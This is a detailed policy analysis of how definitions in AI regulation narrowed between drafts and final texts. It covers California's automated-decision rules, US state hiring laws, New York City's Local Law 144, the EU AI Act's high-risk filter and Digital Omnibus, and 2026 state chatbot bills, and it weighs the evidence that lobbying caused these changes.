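The California Privacy Protection Agency set California's test in regulations under the state's consumer privacy act. Its November 2024 draft covered technology that processes personal information to execute a decision, replace human decision-making, or "substantially facilitate" it. Software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a "key factor", such as when a reviewer relied on a score as a primary reason for the decision. The draft therefore covered many decisions that people made with software's help.

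The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that the draft was too broad and too expensive. Pluribus News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also pressed the agency, which then proposed weaker rules. The version the agency's board adopted in July 2025 dropped "substantially facilitate" and covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

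The agency's staff estimated that the revision would cut first-year costs for the automated-decision rules from about $834 million to about $143 million. About 90% of the businesses the draft covered would no longer have to comply. The new definition does not account for all of these reductions, because the revision also dropped rules on behavioural advertising and on training AI with personal data. The estimates measure only costs to businesses, not the value of the notices and opt-outs people lost.

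The narrower definition matches what business groups requested, and Pluribus News' account supports attributing the change to pressure from the governor. It is harder to establish how far business groups had persuaded him, because he had his own reasons to worry about the state's technology industry and budget.

### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

Similar bills elsewhere did worse. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which would have required impact assessments and steps against bias for high-risk systems, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it as "burdensome", according to Miller (2025) in *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs*.

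In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney tried twice to pass a comprehensive bill. In May 2025 he removed its sections on algorithmic discrimination, and the Senate passed the rest, but it did not become law. He then planned a 2026 bill that would cover AI in employment decisions but not most other sectors. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* (2025) quotes him saying these protections "are the ones that we can get now".

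Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas rewrote his AI bill after business groups and free-market advocates objected. The version enacted in June 2025 bans building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group is not enough by itself to prove intent. This avoids the question of how much software must contribute to a decision, but intent is harder to prove than the software's contribution. An employer that buys a biased scoring tool without knowing about the bias probably doesn't break the law.

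These outcomes don't all have the same cause. Craig Albright of BSA told Pluribus News that officials feared that moving too fast would harm the economy, and that the 2024 election had emboldened opponents of regulation. Conservatives had also come to see rules against algorithmic bias as part of diversity policy. Lobbyists were pushing in a direction that many governors and legislators already favoured.

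### A recruiter who almost never overrules the score

Suppose an employer's software scores 100 job applications. A recruiter sees each application with its score, which she may ignore. Over a year, she departs from the software's recommendation in 2 cases out of 100.

| Test | What the software must do | Is the recruiter's software covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City code, 2021 | "substantially assist or replace" judgement | Probably |
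| New York City rule, 2023 | Be the only factor, outweigh every other one, or overrule another conclusion | Only if the score outweighs everything else |
| Colorado, 2024 | Assist, and be "capable of altering" the outcome | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 | Be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome | Probably |
| California draft, 2024 | Be a "key factor" | Probably |
| California rule, 2025 | Decide "without human involvement" | Only if her review isn't genuine |

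In New York, a recruiter's agreement with the software's score 98 times out of 100 does not show whether the rule covers the software. She might follow the score, or she might read each application carefully and usually reach the same view. If the employer's policy gives experience and the score equal weight, the software is outside the rule on paper, whatever she does in practice. If the software rejects applicants before she sees them, the rule covers it. The department's example requires an audit for a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage.

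Colorado's 2024 test is the easiest to apply, because the score is meant to help the recruiter and could change the result. Under the 2026 test, the employer could argue that the recruiter would have chosen the same people without the software. The attorney general may issue rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions, which could settle such arguments in advance. The 2026 law also requires a reviewer to consider the available evidence and "not default to the system output", but only in the review that a rejected applicant may request. ZwillGen points out that human review does not exempt the original decision from the law.

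In California, a human reviewer can keep software from counting as the decision-maker. If a recruiter understands the software's score, analyses it with the rest of the application and has the power to overrule it, the employer has no duties under the automated-decision rules. If she clicks "approve" without reading, the employer does have those duties. A recruiter who overrules 2% of scores could be doing either, and most of the evidence that would show which is inside the company.

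An employer could measure the software's influence by hiding the score for a while. If the recruiter agreed with the software on 70 of 100 applications without seeing its score, and on 98 when she saw it, the score changed at least 28 of her decisions. None of these laws requires such a test.

### Spreadsheets and simple tools

Companies argue for narrower tests partly because broad ones could cover ordinary software. A word like "assists" could cover a program that extracts years of experience from 1,000 CVs so that a recruiter can sort them, which she could have done by hand. Under Colorado's 2024 act, an employer might have needed a risk-management programme and a yearly assessment for such a tool. A small firm might stop using it, and applicants would gain little. There is also a good argument for lighter rules when a person reviews the decision, because they give employers a reason to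 keep someone involved.

Colorado's 2024 AI act already excluded calculators and spreadsheets unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. New York City's code sets a similar condition for excluding simple tools. The disagreement is over whether to exempt a tool for what it is or for how people use it. Colorado's 2026 law exempts a spreadsheet if it requires human analysis and does not use machine learning, even if a formula in it ranks every applicant by postcode. Such a formula might not have met the 2024 act's definition of AI, but the new exemption removes any doubt that it is excluded.

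California's three conditions are also a better safeguard than New York's rule against a recruiter who approves every ranking unread, at least on paper.

Narrower wording has not made New York City's Local Law 144 much easier to apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls deciding whether the law covers a tool "a highly fact-specific analysis" and recommends that employers examine how they weigh each tool's output. Colorado's 2024 test would have required less of this analysis but would have covered more software.

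### What happened in New York City

New York City began enforcing its law in July 2023, so it is the only one of the three places with a record. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might use it in a way that falls outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, because each employer judges for itself whether its software counts. The low number is therefore poor evidence of lawbreaking, but it shows that the public learned little from the law.

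The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software, so they never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

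All 32 companies in the department's review had already posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore could not detect an employer that had wrongly concluded that the rule did not cover its software, which is the mistake a narrow definition makes most likely.

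The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

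## What counts as AI and as high-risk in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, as under New York City's hiring law, a company makes the first judgement about whether the law covers its software. That company is the employer in New York and usually the provider in the EU, meaning the firm that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. A provider has to apply two definitions. "AI system" determines whether the Act's rules for systems apply at all, and "high-risk" determines whether the heaviest of them do. (General-purpose models such as GPT have separate rules.) Both definitions became narrower between the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the Act published in July 2024, and an amending law changed the definition of "high-risk" again in July 2026.

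### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The 2021 proposal defined software as an AI system if its developers had used at least one technique listed in an annex and it produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the annex without a new law.

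Developers could have applied this list easily, since they know which techniques they used. But the statistical entry covered a lot of ordinary software. Fitting a straight line through past sales is a statistical approach, so a shop's sales forecast could have counted as AI. This would have had little effect on the shop, because the Act imposes few duties outside its listed uses. It mattered more to a bank that scored credit with a simple formula, because credit scoring is a listed use.

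The definition in force describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It does not include a list of AI techniques. Springlex's *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, an annotated copy of the Act, gives the full wording. The definition is close to the one that the OECD, a forum of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the Act.

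Most disputes about the definition will probably be about what "infers" means. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. As under the invented hiring law, a program that gives an applicant five points for a degree and three for each year of experience is therefore not an AI system, but a program that learned those points from past hires is.

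The Act covers some of the older techniques. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists codes for the bodies that assess AI products, including one for expert systems and systems that use search and optimisation. The codes don't define AI, but lawmakers would have had little reason to include one for systems that the Act excludes entirely.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* presents the narrower definition as one result of a lobbying campaign by large technology companies. The two texts clearly show the narrowing, but its cause is less clear. Governments also had a reason to want a definition that other countries share, and the recitals give international convergence as a reason. The evidence so far shows, at most, that the change matched what the companies wanted.

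### How a listed use becomes high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device, or is itself such a product, if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Outside biometrics, providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance.

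Under the 2021 proposal, any system with a listed use was automatically high-risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to classify all AI used in employment as high-risk without a case-by-case assessment. As with Colorado's 2024 test, the objection has some merit, since a program that only converts CVs to another file format can do an applicant little harm.

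The Council and the Parliament each wrote an exemption from the high-risk category. A footnote to Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, an appeal by civil society groups, describes both. The Council exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament exempted systems that posed no significant risk, but required the provider to notify a national authority, which had three months to respond. During the final negotiations the Commission suggested a "filter" with a closed set of conditions, which became Article 6(3).

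The provider applies this filter itself, before the system goes on sale. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the filter by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not release a draft until 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The guidelines were still in draft in late July (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

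A provider first checks whether the system's intended purpose is listed in Annex III. If it is, the provider checks whether the system meets any of four conditions. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking, or labelling documents "less useful" |
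| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Showing where completed benefit checks depart from earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
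| It performs a preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

Under Article 6(3), an exempt system must pose no "significant risk of harm", but the European Commission does not read this as requiring the provider to estimate the risk. In its view, meeting one of the article's conditions is enough even if some risk remains, but providers must interpret the conditions narrowly and the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

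The provider then checks for profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. A system with a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever conditions it meets. Under the draft, if several modules together influence decisions about individuals, the provider must judge them as one system, so a vendor can't get around the test by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts.

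Article 6(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its assessment before the system goes on sale and to register the system in an EU database. The provider must give the documentation to national authorities on request. Authorities can investigate the claim, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

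A human reviewer matters much less in the European Union than in New York or California. The European Commission says in the draft that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, and that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to check the output. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The recruiter who departs from the software's score in 2 cases out of 100 would therefore be using a high-risk system even if she read every application carefully.

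### Two programs for the same recruiter

A vendor might sell an employer two AI programs. One ranks applicants by how well they fit the vacancy, and the other puts every CV into the same layout without changing the content.

Annex III lists AI for recruiting or selecting people, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the ranking program. The program meets none of the four conditions. Ranking is not a narrow procedural task, and it is not preparatory because it evaluates each case. Nobody has completed an assessment that the program could improve or compare with earlier ones. The program also profiles applicants by evaluating their ability to do the job, which would keep it high-risk even if it met a condition.

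The program that reformats CVs may be exempt. The Commission's draft lists converting file formats as an example of a preparatory task, provided that the program gives no weight to the information it finds. The vendor would document its reasoning and register the program. If it sold the two programs as a single product, the exemption would probably no longer apply, because the combined system would influence the decision.

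Software that sorts job applications into folders by job title resembles the exempt school example, while software that sorts them by merit is high-risk. A tool that searches CV databases by criteria the recruiter has set, such as years of experience, and then produces a shortlist falls between these cases, and the European Commission treats it as high-risk. A recruiter could do much the same with a simple search, so Uber's complaint about over-inclusion still applies to part of the employment category. But if the software only applies hand-written rules, it may not be an AI system.

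If the vendor relies on Article 6(3) to exempt its software, it registers the software in a database that regulators, journalists and customers can consult. If it decides that its program is not an AI system, or that hiring is not the program's intended purpose, it registers nothing. A regulator checking the database for wrongly exempted systems would miss those programs, much as New York's department missed employers that had never posted an audit.

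Intended purpose also affects who has to comply. If an employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, contrary to the purpose its maker specified, the employer can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original maker normally has to help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company that knows most about the system may therefore avoid this duty by including a sentence in its terms of use.

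### Who asked for the filter

Corporate Europe Observatory, which has supplied most of the published evidence on this question, campaigns against corporate lobbying and signed the appeal against the filter. Its figures come from public registers. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to the Observatory's search in October. Of these, 185, or two thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022, and about one in ten were with civil society. The Observatory also found that 84 of 97 meetings held by senior Commission officials were with industry, a share its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* gives as 86%.

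These numbers show that industry had far more access than its opponents. They show little about Article 6(3), because a meeting "on AI" could concern any part of the Act. MEPs held the most meetings, 67, in March 2023, when the Parliament was debating general-purpose models.

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained companies' position papers through freedom of information requests. In one, Meta set out its own wording for dozens of articles in a 134-page table laid out like the one the negotiators used. Snap objected to the high-risk label for software that sorts people by biometric traits. Microsoft supported the Parliament's exemption but not the duty to notify authorities, saying they lacked the resources to deal with the notices. It wanted companies to assess their systems internally and show the assessment only on request.

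The final text follows part of Microsoft's request. Providers assess their own systems, no authority has to respond before a sale, and the full assessment stays with the company until a regulator asks for it. But providers must register the system, which Microsoft's proposal would have avoided, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Observatory calls the filter a victory for lobbyists, but its account includes no email or witness showing that a company's request led negotiators to adopt it. The Council had also proposed its own exemption before the final negotiations began.

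The Parliament's own lawyers raised the main objection with negotiators, warning that the compromise left producers "wide room" to decide whether their systems were high-risk, which they thought conflicted with the Act's purpose. Negotiators made some adjustments and agreed on the filter in principle in late October 2023.

More than 115 organisations, including consumer associations and digital-rights groups, signed the appeal that Amnesty International published. They argued that a company subject to the law should not decide whether the law applied to it. They expected the change to create legal uncertainty, split the EU market as countries interpreted the exemption differently, and put careful developers at a disadvantage to unscrupulous ones. They also doubted that national authorities had enough staff to check the self-assessments.

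Microsoft and the civil society groups agreed that authorities were short of resources but drew opposite conclusions. Microsoft's argument is partly reasonable, since an authority that can't read thousands of notices gains little from receiving them. But an authority with so few resources is also unlikely to request many assessments, so a company that wrongly exempts itself runs little risk. The danger of covering too many systems is a good reason to have an exemption, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether a system qualifies. The Parliament's version also exempted harmless systems, but gave an authority three months to object.

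The groups' appeal addressed the Council's and Parliament's drafts, and the final filter is tighter than Parliament's open-ended test of significant risk. For hiring software, the profiling rule removes most of the danger they described, at least on paper. Their objection is stronger for software that influences decisions without evaluating anyone, such as a program that sets the order in which an official sees the documents in a visa file. Under the Commission's draft, a program that ranks or hides documents this way would not qualify for the exemption, but the provider is the first to decide whether it qualifies.

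### Military and national security uses

Member governments themselves obtained one of the Act's largest exclusions. Article 2(3) leaves out AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The 2021 proposal excluded only military systems, and member governments added defence and national security during negotiations in the Council. The Corporate Europe Observatory reported during the final negotiations that these governments wanted broad exemptions for national security and law enforcement and were unlikely to compromise.

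The exclusion depends on what the system is for. A face-search program made only for an intelligence service is outside the Act. If the police use the same program, the Act applies, and remote biometric identification is high-risk or, in some cases, banned. A program sold for both intelligence and police use is also covered. The exclusion applies whether a public body or a private contractor does the work, so defence suppliers benefit too.

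Governments justify the exclusion by citing the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. The treaties may not require an exclusion this broad. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to keep or hand over data for security purposes. Ministers also had their own interest in the exclusion, because their agencies use the systems it exempts.

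The exclusion in Article 2(3) suggests that not every exemption comes from company lobbying. Governments wanted it, negotiated the text and voted for it. The Observatory describes technology firms' growing military business, but it cites no company asking for the exclusion.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year late.

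The main official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Companies do much of the work in these bodies. A participant told the Observatory that a firm might have one employee and six or seven consultants in a group. This is evidence that companies influence the content of the standards, but not that they caused the delay.

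The delay also permanently affects which systems are covered, because the Act largely exempts those on the market before the duties start. These systems become subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets a provider keep selling a model once it has lawfully sold one unit. A vendor that launches an applicant-ranking program in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to meet them all. Vendors update most software often, which should limit this advantage, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid improvements that count as significant changes.

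The Commission had also wanted to end the registration of systems exempted under Article 6(3). The Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but removed the provider's short summary of why the system qualified and the list of countries where it was on sale from the form. An outsider can still see which condition the provider relied on, but has to ask a regulator for the provider's reasoning.

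Under the amended definition of "safety component", a component of a product now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or the non-safety side of quality control does not count, but any component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. Software that chooses how brown an oven makes the toast is probably outside the definition, unless a fault could overheat the oven. The new wording mostly removes doubtful cases, and the failure rule limits how far a manufacturer can use it.

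Smaller firms got lighter duties, but their size does not exempt them from the Act. Small and medium-sized companies, and a new class of somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, can use a simplified form for technical documentation. Small mid-caps also now face lower maximum fines.

Some changes went against companies or against the Commission's original plan. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce either and lack adequate safeguards. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced a start date tied to the readiness of standards with fixed dates, and kept a duty to support staff training in AI that the Commission had wanted to make voluntary. The fixed dates are the latest ones the Commission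 had proposed, so companies gained certainty without losing any time to comply.

According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC said that the result weakened key protections, while the trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope called it a missed opportunity to simplify further. The trade groups' disappointment doesn't show that lobbying failed, since a group that gets part of what it wants still has reason to ask for the rest. But companies did get less on registration and training than the Commission had proposed.

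The largest unsettled change affects products that already have their own safety laws. Machinery has moved out of the AI Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery regulation. By August 2028, the Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that give a consistent level of protection. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must decide by August 2027 which of the Act's duties to limit because product law already protects people equally well. Manufacturers reasonably object to doing the same paperwork twice. Whether people near an AI-controlled machine lose any protection depends on rules the Commission has yet to write, and its consultation on them will get far less public attention than the Act did.

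## Exempt products in the chatbot laws of 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies software mainly by its intended purpose. Several American chatbot bills of 2026 also based coverage on where the software runs, so they would have covered an assistant sold as a phone app and exempted the same assistant inside a search engine. Legislators in Colorado and Hawaii added, removed and rewrote such exemptions in successive drafts within a few months.

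The bills followed a series of deaths. Families sued chatbot companies after teenagers died by suicide, and Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled suits in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, 2026). In March a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had urged his son towards a mass-casualty attack and then suicide (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026). *Oregon SB 1546*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, counts 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026.

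### Oregon's law

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers an "artificial intelligence companion", meaning a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that lacks any one of these features is outside the law.

Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take breaks, prevent romantic role-play between adults and minors, and avoid rewards meant to prolong use. An injured user can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and may recover legal fees.

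Oregon's chatbot law exempts software used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, smart speakers, and video-game characters that talk only about the game. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes this scope as narrower than that of similar laws in California and Washington, which also allow private suits. The bill passed the Senate 26 to 1 and the House 52 to 0. The governor signed it on 31 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*.

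### What the six bills changed

In March 2026, Transformer's news report *Six states, one playbook* described bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho as structurally similar to Oregon's. Their main duties do resemble Oregon's, but at least three use a broader definition. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) covered publicly available AI that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". That describes ChatGPT, which Oregon's law may not cover because the chatbot is not designed mainly as a companion.

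The Colorado bill then exempted "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program", unless the host was itself a conversational AI service. A search engine or social network is not one, so a chatbot inside either would be exempt. Transformer found an exemption of this kind in every bill except Georgia's. Such exemptions favour companies that already own a popular service, since a start-up whose only product is a chatbot has no other service to build it into.

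The Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026) used the same clause, but its definition also expressly included systems "integrated into" another platform. A court would have had to decide how a chatbot could be integrated into a social network without being a feature of it. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, read the clause as exempting Google's Gemini and Meta AI. He is probably right about the versions built into other services, but not about the stand-alone apps.

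The bills also changed the knowledge standard. Hawaii required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor before the extra protections applied. Colorado's wording was almost the same. Arizona's child disclosure rules applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a child who used a chatbot without signing in would not get the disclosures.

Suppose that 1,000 children use a general assistant. When they opened their accounts, 200 gave their real age and 500 gave a false one, but those 500 write about their teachers and homework. The other 300 use the assistant as guests, and 100 of them also write about school. If talk of school gives a company reason to believe that a user is a minor, Oregon's standard would cover 800 of the children, assuming the law covered the assistant at all. A "reasonable certainty" standard might cover only the 200 who gave their real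 age. Arizona's wording would exclude all 300 guests, whatever they wrote.

The third change limited who could sue. Hawaii's bill let the attorney general seek $1,000 per violation, up to $1 million per operator, or actual damages if they were greater. It ruled out "a private right of action to enforce this section" and barred anyone from using a violation to support a private suit under another law. Colorado also left enforcement to the attorney general.

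### Colorado and Hawaii rewrite the exemption

Colorado's House removed the exemption for built-in features in April. The version it passed, also titled *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), based exemptions on what the software did. A smart speaker, for instance, stayed exempt only if it could not produce sexually explicit material or maintain a dialogue about suicide. The House also required operators to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable methods" and raised the penalty for each unlawful output from $1,000 to $5,000. It did not add a right for individuals to sue.

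A Senate committee restored the feature exemption in a narrower form on 5 May. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), the exemption did not apply to features of social media platforms or to software designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence. The amendment also let a smart speaker that could discuss suicide keep its exemption, provided it could not encourage such a dialogue. Senator Iman Jodeh, one of the bill's sponsors, moved the amendment, according to minutes published by the Colorado General Assembly (2026).

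Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's chatbot bill on 29 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act kept the duty to estimate ages (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). The Senate passed four more amendments after the committee vote, so the exemption's final wording may differ from the committee's. The act evidently kept some exemptions, since the lawyers Fox and Shah (2026) titled their piece *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*.

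Healthier Colorado celebrated the law in *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), but some advocates thought the bill did not go far enough, according to a *Denver Post* story in the *Miami Herald*.

Hawaii's legislature dropped the whole list of exemptions and narrowed the definition instead. The bill it sent to the governor, *S.B. No. 3001, C.D. 1* (2026), covers only an "AI companion", defined by almost the same three features as in Oregon. It therefore covers a companion inside a social network but probably not a general assistant, even as a stand-alone app. The bill also defines a user as someone with an account, although the original version expressly included guests. It keeps "reasonable certainty" and the bar on private suits.

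The other bills had made less progress by 19 March. Georgia's had passed the Senate, Idaho's was awaiting a second reading in that state's Senate, and Nebraska's seemed likely to die in committee. Arizona's had passed the House, and the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Engrossed House Bill*, the text with the Senate's amendments, still contained the exemption for built-in features.

The table applies the main versions to three products.

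| Version | Stand-alone companion app | Assistant inside a search engine or social network | General assistant used without an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, enacted | Covered | Covered only if designed as a companion | Probably not covered |
| Colorado, as introduced | Covered | Exempt | Covered, but child protections need reasonable certainty about age |
| Colorado, after the Senate committee | Covered | Covered in a social network, but usually exempt in a search engine | Covered, and the operator must estimate the user's age |
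| Hawaii, as introduced | Covered | Probably exempt | Covered, but child protections need reasonable certainty about age |
| Hawaii, final text | Covered | Covered only if designed as a companion | Probably not covered |
| Arizona, Senate text | Covered | Exempt | Covered, but probably without the child protections |

Every version covers companion apps, so the disputes were about general assistants. These are probably the chatbots that most children use, and some of the lawsuits concern them. Hawaii's final text removed the exemption that critics had attacked but probably covers fewer of these assistants than the original bill did.

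### Age checks and lawsuits

Industry groups argue that stricter knowledge standards would lead companies to collect more data about everyone. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress told Transformer that nobody can verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". His group argued that even Hawaii's standard could push companies into age checks. Hawaii's legislators accepted part of this argument and wrote in their final text that regulation should avoid forcing companies to collect identity documents.

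The Young People's Alliance, a youth-led advocacy group, made the opposite complaint about the same clause. Its co-founder Mick Tobin argued in the Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001 SD2 Testimony* (2026) that a company could avoid reaching "reasonable certainty" by never asking users their age and by ignoring hints in their messages. He proposed a duty whenever a company "should reasonably know" that a user is a minor.

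Tobin's objection seems stronger for Hawaii, whose bill did not require anyone to check ages. The privacy argument is stronger in Colorado, where operators must now estimate users' ages. A standard like Oregon's falls between the two. It lets a company rely on information it already has, but it may also encourage it to search children's conversations for signs of their age.

Industry groups also warn that private lawsuits would multiply. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups, told California's governor that a 2025 chatbot bill, SB 243, would invite "speculative lawsuits" that small companies could not easily afford. If an operator in Oregon injured 10,000 users with one violation each, it could owe them $10 million before legal fees, whereas Hawaii's original bill would have capped the civil penalty at $1 million. However, Oregon plaintiffs must show a loss or other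 injury, which should exclude users who merely noticed a missing disclaimer.

Supporters of private suits reply that attorneys general lack the staff to enforce these laws alone. New York City's hiring law offers some support for this, since the city relied mainly on complaints and found few violations. Jaisimha also told Hawaii's legislators that technology companies had been neutral on private suits in California, Oregon and Washington. That claim can't be true of the whole industry, given the start-ups' letter about SB 243.

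Families can still sue under ordinary law. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the claims they already make, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Hawaii's final text leaves other legal duties in place, but a family could not use a breach of the chatbot rules to support its case and would have to prove the company's wrongdoing separately.

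Trade groups wanted exemptions for a different reason. NetChoice told the Hawaii committee that the definition could cover tutoring tools and customer-service bots, and CTIA, which represents wireless companies, supplied wording to exempt customer service. Their concern was reasonable, but it does not justify exempting a general chatbot just because it is built into another product. Colorado's House addressed the concern by exempting shopping and customer-support software directly.

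### How strong the evidence about Google is

Transformer reported that Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. The Hawaii Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* and *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* both list Google among the supporters in that state. A Google representative also suggested changes to the text at a hearing there on 18 March. The written testimony for that hearing includes letters from NetChoice, TechNet and CTIA but none from Google, so it does not show what changes Google asked for.

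Google therefore wanted these bills to pass, but that does not show that it requested the exemption for built-in features, because it had other reasons to support them. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for federal rules on chatbot disclaimers, game-like rewards and questions about self-harm, and the bills contain similar duties. Google may also have preferred these bills to stricter ones, such as Hawaii's HB 1782, which would have let families sue.

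The bills' wording points to a common source. Colorado and Hawaii introduced the same six exemptions in the same order and almost the same words, and Arizona's list begins the same way. But as with the copied GDPR amendments, matching text is not enough to establish who wrote the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply whole bills and then use proxy groups to suggest local support. She described a general practice and offered no draft or email from these six states.

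Bagchi, whose group counts Google as a member, gave the most direct account. He said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. This is good evidence that Google made requests, since Bagchi had little reason to exaggerate them. It does not link Google to the exemption, and neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about it. Hawaii dropped the exemption from its final text, so the law there has no matching language.

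Other industry requests in Hawaii match the final text more closely. A Senate draft had added limits on targeted advertising and on profiling users to keep them engaged. TechNet objected to these limits, NetChoice asked legislators to remove them, and the final text contains neither limit. But legislators kept the annual reports that NetChoice opposed, and they added a ban on chatbot messages that discourage a child from leaving. The letters don't show why legislators dropped the limits.

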